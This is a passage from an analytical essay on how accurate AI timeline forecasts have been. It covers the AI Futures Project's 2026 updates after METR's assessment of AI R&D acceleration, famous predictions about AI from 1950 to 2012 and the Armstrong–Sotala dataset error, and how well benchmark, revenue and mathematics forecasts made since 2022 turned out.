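The August update relied less on time horizons and added revenue and coding uplift. For revenue, the forecasters extrapolated an AI company's income to a level they guessed would accompany an automated coder. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one, and a threshold of 20 for the uplift. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

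Uplift has a clearer endpoint than a time horizon does, but estimates of current uplift differ. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Changing Kokotajlo's starting value from 2 to 1.2 would move his date to about May 2029, and changing it to 4 would move the date to September 2027.

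Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each one. They admit that they may have unconsciously favored numbers that fit their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

The published forecasts also include adjustments by hand. Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. His estimate reaches a 90% chance of an automated coder in October 2070, while Kokotajlo's reaches 90% in April 2030. Both are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and Kokotajlo built the model together, so the forty-year gap between their dates shows that the model leaves a great deal to judgment.

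### The November surprise

On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the group its strongest evidence yet. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, so that a year's worth of progress takes seven months. Even the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

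All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, again assuming no substantial slowdown. Kokotajlo previously gave the superhuman researcher even odds of arriving before 2029.

To get the new dates, the authors kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman researcher is February 2027. This is a strange way to use a model that had just been badly wrong about the acceleration, since whatever caused that error could also make its later predictions wrong. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

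They reasonably reply that much simpler methods give similar dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Extrapolating the uplift that employees report gives mid-2028. None of these extrapolations includes further acceleration from automation. But they all depend heavily on data from one company, and some of that data is employees' opinions of their own productivity.

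Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR warns that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. Sarma and colleagues had already complained that influential AI forecasting models lack independent validation, and recommended that outsiders test them as severely as scientists test climate models.

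Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, went further than the group. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her own model had pointed to the 2050s six years earlier.

### Tests and real work

Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real research work, published two weeks after METR's assessment, supports the opposite conclusion. Naam found a gap of a factor of 33 at OpenAI. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by only about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. A widening gap would be more serious, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer than 3.6 months, and the doubling time affected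 the dates most in the calculation above.

Naam responds to critics of the comparison, who suggested that some of the internal tasks might have been impossible or that Anthropic might be far ahead of its rivals. Such a lead could reconcile much of the evidence, since Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR assessed Anthropic. A few months of data also can't establish a slower trend. But the comparison is still the best objection to the 2027 dates, because it concerns the kind of work that AI would have to take over.

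The difference between tests and work matters most for research taste. It is easy to train AI by reinforcement learning when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and much harder when success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America's example of the harder case is choosing a new research direction. In August the group argued that research taste was improving quickly, partly because early results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts. But those results came from tasks with checkable answers, and the models failed at METR's task of designing new evaluations, which has no such answers.

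### Updating or instability?

Forecasters who take new evidence seriously will revise their dates often, but revisions that anyone could predict would be suspicious. If Kokotajlo had expected in April that by August he would forecast an earlier date, he should have changed his forecast in April.

The group does reasonably well on this test. In December 2025 it moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is hardly evidence of bias. The changes from April to August were also well within the ranges the group had given.

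The November revision is harder to defend as a routine update. Events that good forecasters give less than a 4% chance do happen, but rarely, so the model's range was more likely too narrow, as Cotra's was in 2020. The revision was still reasonable if METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is about right, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. At 1.3, there would be much less reason to move the dates to 2027.

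## What became of the predictions made between 1950 and 2012?

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of the dates they gave have passed. We can check those predictions, unlike forecasts for 2030 or 2050. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original sources. Most of the famous ones were wrong, though popular accounts of some are partly false.

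### The famous predictions

Alan Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, made a narrower prediction than people usually remember. It concerned his imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that in about fifty years, ordinary questioners who had five minutes to decide would correctly tell the machine from the person at most 70% of the time. He was therefore predicting that by about 2000 a machine would fool questioners at least 30% of the time.

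No machine is known to have fulfilled Turing's prediction by 2000. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a test in which judges had five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, and usually took GPT-4.5 for the human. LLaMa-3.1 passed for the human 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, 23%. The prediction came true 25 years late, or somewhat less if an earlier model could have reached 30%.

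Turing expected a harder version of the game, with no questions barred, to take much longer. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance at it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The earliest date that allows, 2052, is still a quarter of a century away. The time limit seems to matter a great deal. When *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed it, only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person, though GPT-4 was far weaker than the models of late 2026.

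Simon and Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, made four bolder predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of a talk from November 1957. Within ten years, they wrote, a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. None of this had happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov until 1997, thirty years late (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

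Herbert Simon stood by his predictions. When Rapaport and Simon (1998) discussed them by email, Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He had a point about the direction of progress, since computers did eventually win at chess and prove important theorems, but chess took forty years rather than the ten he had predicted.

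The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. This assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Like the LEAP panel, he separated "when" from "whether", but his range for "when" ended in 1989 and was much too narrow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) moved the date to 1978 and admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that a machine far more intelligent than any human would exist by the end of the century. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24 since 1959.

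Marvin Minsky, who helped organize the founding workshop on AI, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." This prediction is hard to call wrong because he said "may". In 1967 he was less guarded and wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation later, in the 1990s, most of them were still beyond what machines could do.

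### Legends

The most extreme quotation from the period is probably unreliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also gets Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. Minsky later recalled that he and his colleague John McCarthy had agreed an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of either man giving such a range before 1977.

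Simon did write his best-known line, a 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that he meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage predicts that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face services. This defends Simon less well than it seems to, because people can have a comparative advantage at a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger elsewhere. Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do, not what employers would use them for, and he was wrong.

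### How typical were the optimists?

Simon and Newell had a reputation for optimism at the time. Burck (1964) discussed them under the heading "The optimistic extremists" in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*. But even Arthur Samuel, who had taught a computer to play checkers and whose views Burck placed near the center of the field, thought businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees in twenty years or so. That took about forty years longer than he expected.

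Other prominent scientists were skeptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a bridge "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it". In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered several bets on what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser also points out that most early AI papers gave no dates. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a prediction, so the published predictions probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

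When Michie polled computer scientists in 1972, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the median at 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. However, the questionnaire seems to have offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, so the true median could have been anywhere from 1992 to 2022. Either way, most respondents did not expect human-level AI within 20 years.

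By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realized how hard human-level AI would be, so it is also a myth that they kept promising it every decade. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area and could save companies money. Senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high.

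### Ninety-five predictions

A few famous quotations can't show how well people predict AI in general. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions published since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, had collected them. Ninety-five of the predictions gave some kind of date for when AI would have roughly human abilities.

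To compare the predictions, Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If forecasters gave a year for a 50% chance, he used it. If they gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a source reported several experts' views, he took the median expert's. Some people gave dates only for partial or superintelligent AI, and he left those dates unchanged. He had to interpret vague statements. For example, a prediction made in 2000 that AI would arrive "during this century" would become 2050 if he read it as a range and 2100 if he read it as a deadline.

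The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years, so at least one prediction in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more. When Armstrong and colleagues returned to the data in 2014, they found a standard deviation of 26 years even after excluding every date beyond 2100.

About a third of the predictions said AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts in this range. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and were probably repeating past mistakes.

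### The misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) noted that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One of the eight columns recording how each person had reached a prediction was called "expert authority", and it apparently marked predictions that relied on expert intuition without further reasons. Exactly 62 predictions had this mark, the same as the reported number of experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they must have misread the column.

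An expert who gave an argument would therefore have counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted an expert could have counted as an expert. Darrach was in the "expert" group. Good, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others were in both groups, because the collection included more than one prediction from each of them. Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by the forecasters' actual backgrounds.

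| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates should be dropped, because the two groups' dates look quite different, although the groups are small. The difference doesn't show that the experts were right. As with safety researchers, people may have gone into AGI research because they already expected human-level AI soon.

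The finding that forecasters contradict one another still holds, because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. The cluster of predictions around twenty years ahead also holds, at least for the collection as a whole, though it is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers. But the cluster isn't good evidence of bias, because even unbiased forecasts would be more common at some distances than at others. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found only weak evidence of a preference for dates around twenty years ahead and little reason to attribute it to bias.

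The resemblance between failed predictions and the rest is also weaker evidence than Armstrong and Sotala thought. A prediction could count as a failure in 2012 only if its date had already passed, so a 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2060 could not be in that group, however bad the reasoning. Fifteen cases selected in this way can't show that newer forecasters are making the same mistakes.

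The earliest forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic. AI Impacts (2015) found that all six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time (½⁶). But the six include some of the best-known AI pioneers, and people probably remember them partly for their bold predictions.

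The collection is also far from a random sample. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012.

### When experts judge well

Armstrong and Sotala also had a more general reason to distrust AI timelines, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect it. Psychological research suggests that how well experts perform depends more on the task than on the expert. Weather forecasters, for example, make similar forecasts hundreds of times a year and find out the next day whether it rained. Someone predicting human-level AI in 2012 had neither advantage. The table covers the most relevant conditions from a list by the psychologist James Shanteau.

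| Experts judge better when | AI timelines in 2012 | AI timelines in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They get prompt feedback | Almost none | Within months for short-term progress, none for arrival |
| They can break the problem into parts | Possible, but many didn't try | Several published models do |
| They have data and models to help | Rarely | Often |
| The task repeats | No | Only for short-term forecasts |
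| They agree on what they are judging | No | No |

Feedback on forecasts has improved the most. Good had to wait until 1978 to learn that his 1962 guess was wrong. The AI Futures Project learned within three months that it had underestimated how fast AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Forecasters can now check predictions about test scores and other short-term results. These checks don't directly test a predicted date for HLMI, because someone could become very good at predicting coding benchmarks and still be badly wrong about when a machine could replace a nurse.

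Breaking the problem into parts lets critics find mistakes, such as Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. But if nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, estimating it in a separate step doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a further difficulty, the difference between grind and insight. Project managers can often estimate how long a large but familiar job will take, because it mostly requires time and money, but predicting when someone will have a new idea is much harder. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859, because nobody knew how to predict when it would be solved.

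Forecasts that extend a trend in computing power or time horizons assume that incremental work will be enough, or that new ideas will keep coming at the usual rate. That assumption has held up well in recent years, but it could still fail if, for example, continual learning needs an idea that nobody has had. AI may supply some of the missing ideas, which would bring them sooner but wouldn't make their timing much easier to predict.

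### "They were wrong before"

The failure of past AI forecasts is not a good reason to dismiss new ones, though people often argue that it is. Until an event happens, every forecast of it whose date has passed is wrong. We would therefore see the same record of failure in 2034 whether HLMI was going to arrive in 2035 or was impossible.

Most of the predicted dates have not yet arrived. In the cleaned-up collection that AI Impacts describes in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date at which AI becomes more likely than not is 2037, which doesn't look unreasonable in late 2026.

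The failures that do exist are also weaker evidence than they seem. All fifteen predictions failed because human-level AI didn't exist by 2012, so they aren't fifteen separate reasons for doubt. How much that one fact should raise the probability of never depends on how strongly someone had expected success by then. Suppose a person in 1957 gave human-level AI a 10% chance of never arriving and, if it did arrive, a 30% chance of doing so by 2012. Their probability of never should have risen only to about 14%. If the 30% had been 90%, it should have risen to 53%, but a person that confident should also have considered that their dates might have been too early.

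Chess is a useful test because we know how it turned out. *ComputerChess History*, written before Kasparov's defeat, acknowledged that Simon's ten-year prediction had failed but said a computer might beat Kasparov within a few years, and one did. Someone who dismissed this forecast because of Simon's mistake would have been wrong, and would have overlooked an important difference: strong chess programs existed by then. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggests that Simon's prediction about all human work may likewise have been wrong only about timing.

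A more reasonable response to the record is to move optimistic forecasts later. AI Impacts guessed that public statements are less than a decade too early because of what people choose to publish, and that forecasts from groups selected for optimism are about two decades too early. But this correction can make a forecast worse, as it would have for Cotra's in 2020, because her main mistake had already made her date too late.

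The early failures are most useful as evidence about methods. Simon and his colleagues had a few impressive programs and assumed that the rest of intelligence would soon follow. Some early researchers thought that a program that mastered chess would capture the core of human thought. The organizers of the 1956 workshop had solved many hard technical problems and, according to Armstrong and colleagues, would have seemed the most reliable forecasters available. But they didn't yet know that tasks people find easy, such as understanding a sentence or recognizing a face, can be much harder for computers than advanced mathematics.

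A careful outsider might have noticed the problem. Muehlhauser suspects he could have been swept up in the optimism after less than 15 hours of reading, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits this is easy to think in hindsight.

The same question arises about the 2027 dates, since today's models do best at tasks with answers a computer can check, much as the early programs did best at games and proofs. The parallel is imperfect, because current systems can already do a large share of the work in several professions, while the programs of 1957 could do almost none. But the models still failed when METR asked them to design new AI tests, and a forecaster who assumes that this kind of judgment will be easy to add later is making an assumption much like Simon's.

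## How accurate have forecasts since 2022 been?

Many forecasts about AI since 2022 give a number, a date and a way to check the result, so people can score them more strictly than the predictions of Simon or Minsky. They cover things like test scores and revenue, which can be checked within a few years, and they show whether forecasters have recently expected too much or too little of AI.

### The 2022 tournament

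In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts entered a tournament with 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 had answers, and the organizers summarized the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
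|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On every row, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so each result favors the experts by that factor. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65 to one, but that counts much the same surprise four times, because all the results came from language models improving faster than people expected.

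These forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

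### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about what the state of AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
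| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using ordinary software) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for the five tests were good, apart from Cybench, but some of that accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from afterward was about 10% too high. Combined, they happened to match the result almost exactly.

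Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so they were probably readier than most people to predict fast progress, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given about $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

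Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 77% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration overall, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

They did less well on questions about danger. OpenAI rates how risky its own models are, and the survey asked whether it would raise each rating during the year. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Researchers often score such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecast scores 0. These three average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%. Three questions are too few to judge anyone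 by, but people were better at predicting test scores than at predicting what companies would conclude from them.

### Forecasts for 2026

In October 2026, Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the AI Digest respondents' forecast for the end of 2025.

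LEAP's reports support his account, though some details differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on December 20, 2025, and soon afterward OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. One reader of the institute's post noted that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 53% would mean eight. Either score came years earlier than the median expert expected, but 15 problems are a narrow basis for judging the experts.

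Todd also writes that most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI had already reached it in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This was slightly less than experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year.

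The experts seem to have relied on METR's original estimate that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which was out of date by the time of the survey. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and doubling at that rate would bring it to the experts' answer of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 7.5 hours, within the range of five to nine hours that Todd had given.

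Todd blames his early errors on a similar mistake. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low test score can rise. If a score recently doubled from 2% to 4%, a comparable rise from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

According to Todd, AI revenue and the use of AI at work also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

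### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest error concerned mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each solution, but people had solved only one by 2026. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026, and AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Between those two results, by Todd's account, AI also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

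The median was 28 years too late, but the researchers may still have thought a solution in 2026 was possible. Someone who gave even odds of a solution by 2054, and thought success equally likely in every year until it came, would put the chance at about 2.4% a year, or 4% by September 2026. The researchers' actual figure may have been lower, since many presumably expected progress to take time to build up.

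People who had seen much newer models were surprised as well. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. That group included AI systems, which by then matched or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the result. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One correct forecast doesn't show that Schmidt is a good forecaster, because many people make bold predictions about AI and some will come true.

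Todd's explanation makes it less likely that this miss was just bad luck. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights, but in mathematics, at least, the gap was much narrower. Many people had shared his view, and Armstrong and colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis itself as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could predict.

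Moving every date for HLMI 28 years earlier would still be wrong. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected this milestone to come after HLMI, so they had the order wrong. They may have underestimated AI in general, but they may mainly have overestimated how hard mathematics is for a machine, compared with jobs such as nursing whose results a computer can't easily check.

### Claims that came too early

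Company leaders have tended to make the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 had come true, the forecast of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. Three of the four failures came from people who run AI companies:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
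- Elon Musk of xAI predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The other failure was a prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The success rate was one in five, but the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less careful than most. Musk's claim was wrong, but some of the others are hard to grade. Whether Amodei's came true depends on whose code counts, and whether Altman's did depends on what it means to join the workforce. Anthropic's programming agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, as Lifland and Kokotajlo point out, while agents meant to act as personal assistants struggled to find users.

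Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked quite well. This correction is useful for short-term claims but risky for longer ones, because nobody has tested it over longer periods. If a chief executive promises AGI in two years, for example, the same rule gives two to six years.

People who expected AI to transform the economy by now were also wrong. Most forecasters didn't expect large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd notes there haven't been any. A few respondents to the AI Digest's survey thought more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem by the end of 2025, partly because they expected AI to take jobs. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

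This is compatible with revenue growing faster than almost anyone predicted, because annual revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Someone could therefore be right about AI's abilities and the success of AI companies but wrong about how soon other people would notice a difference.

### The score of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, contains enough numerical predictions to compare its pace with that of real events. A pace of 100% means real progress is on the scenario's schedule. At 80%, the progress it predicts for one year takes 15 months.

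In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, based on its predictions for 2025. They later raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. Some predictions were much less accurate than others. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was about $20 billion. For September 2026 it predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

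This is an impressive record for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. The scenario was meant to describe the single most likely course of events, but its authors' median dates were later, so they had some reason to expect a pace below 100% of the scenario's.

The exact percentage deserves less trust, because Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and had to make many choices in doing so. The February figure of 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%. Progress on time horizons was 104% as fast as in a typical run of their original model, but only 66% as fast as on the curve they had published. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error.

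Most of the graded predictions also concern the period before AI automates AI research, while the scenario is best known for its predictions about what follows. The newest evidence on this points to a faster pace than the scenario's. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This is a rough estimate for one company, so it doesn't show whether events overall are ahead of the scenario.

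### Many misses, few causes

Forecasts of AI's abilities since 2022 have mostly been too slow, but the list contains fewer independent tests of this than it appears to. MATH, FrontierMath, the olympiad and the Millennium problems all measure mathematics, while SWE-bench, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizons mostly measure programming. A single better training method found in 2024 could have made dozens of forecasts too low. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere keep failing, but he also reports that some experts don't think there is a problem.

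The accuracy of forecasts also depends on which questions were asked. Forecasters need questions they can score, and developers can train their models to do well on tasks that are easy to score. Epoch AI warns that RE-Bench has cleaner tasks and better feedback than real AI research, which can involve millions of lines of code. HLMI also includes running a school and caring for a patient, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about whether AI could do either.

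### From two years to thirty

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for the field, listed as an open question whether short-term results can validate longer-term forecasts before their target dates.

Early evidence suggests that short-term accuracy does little to show whose long-term forecasts are better. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest's survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted scores on the five tests about equally well. Epoch AI suggests that this is because two people can agree that test scores will rise quickly but disagree about how much the scores have to do with human-level AI, so accurate short-term forecasts can't show which of them has the better date.

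Researchers have also checked how old long-range forecasts turned out, with mixed results. Kott and Perconti (2018) summarize several such studies in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Fye and colleagues counted a technology forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 2026 for 2056 would succeed if the event happened between 2047 and 2065. By this standard, 38% to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for more distant dates did, even though they were allowed larger errors. Albright found that about 80% of experts' 1967 forecasts about computers and communication in 2000 were correct, compared with less than half in other fields.

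Kott and Perconti checked 81 predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged them quite accurate. But they checked only whether each technology existed by 2020. A prediction of armed drones would count as correct whether drones arrived in 2019 or twenty years earlier, so their result is weak evidence of how well people predict dates.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined these three studies and found it hard to learn much from any of them. Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities. There was also usually no simple method to compare them with, so an impressive score might only mean that the questions were easy. Many forecasts were too vague to grade, such as one from 1964 that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

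*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, the researchers asked specialists and other educated forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. Specialists on nuclear weapons did better than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists on borders had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092). Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future, 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

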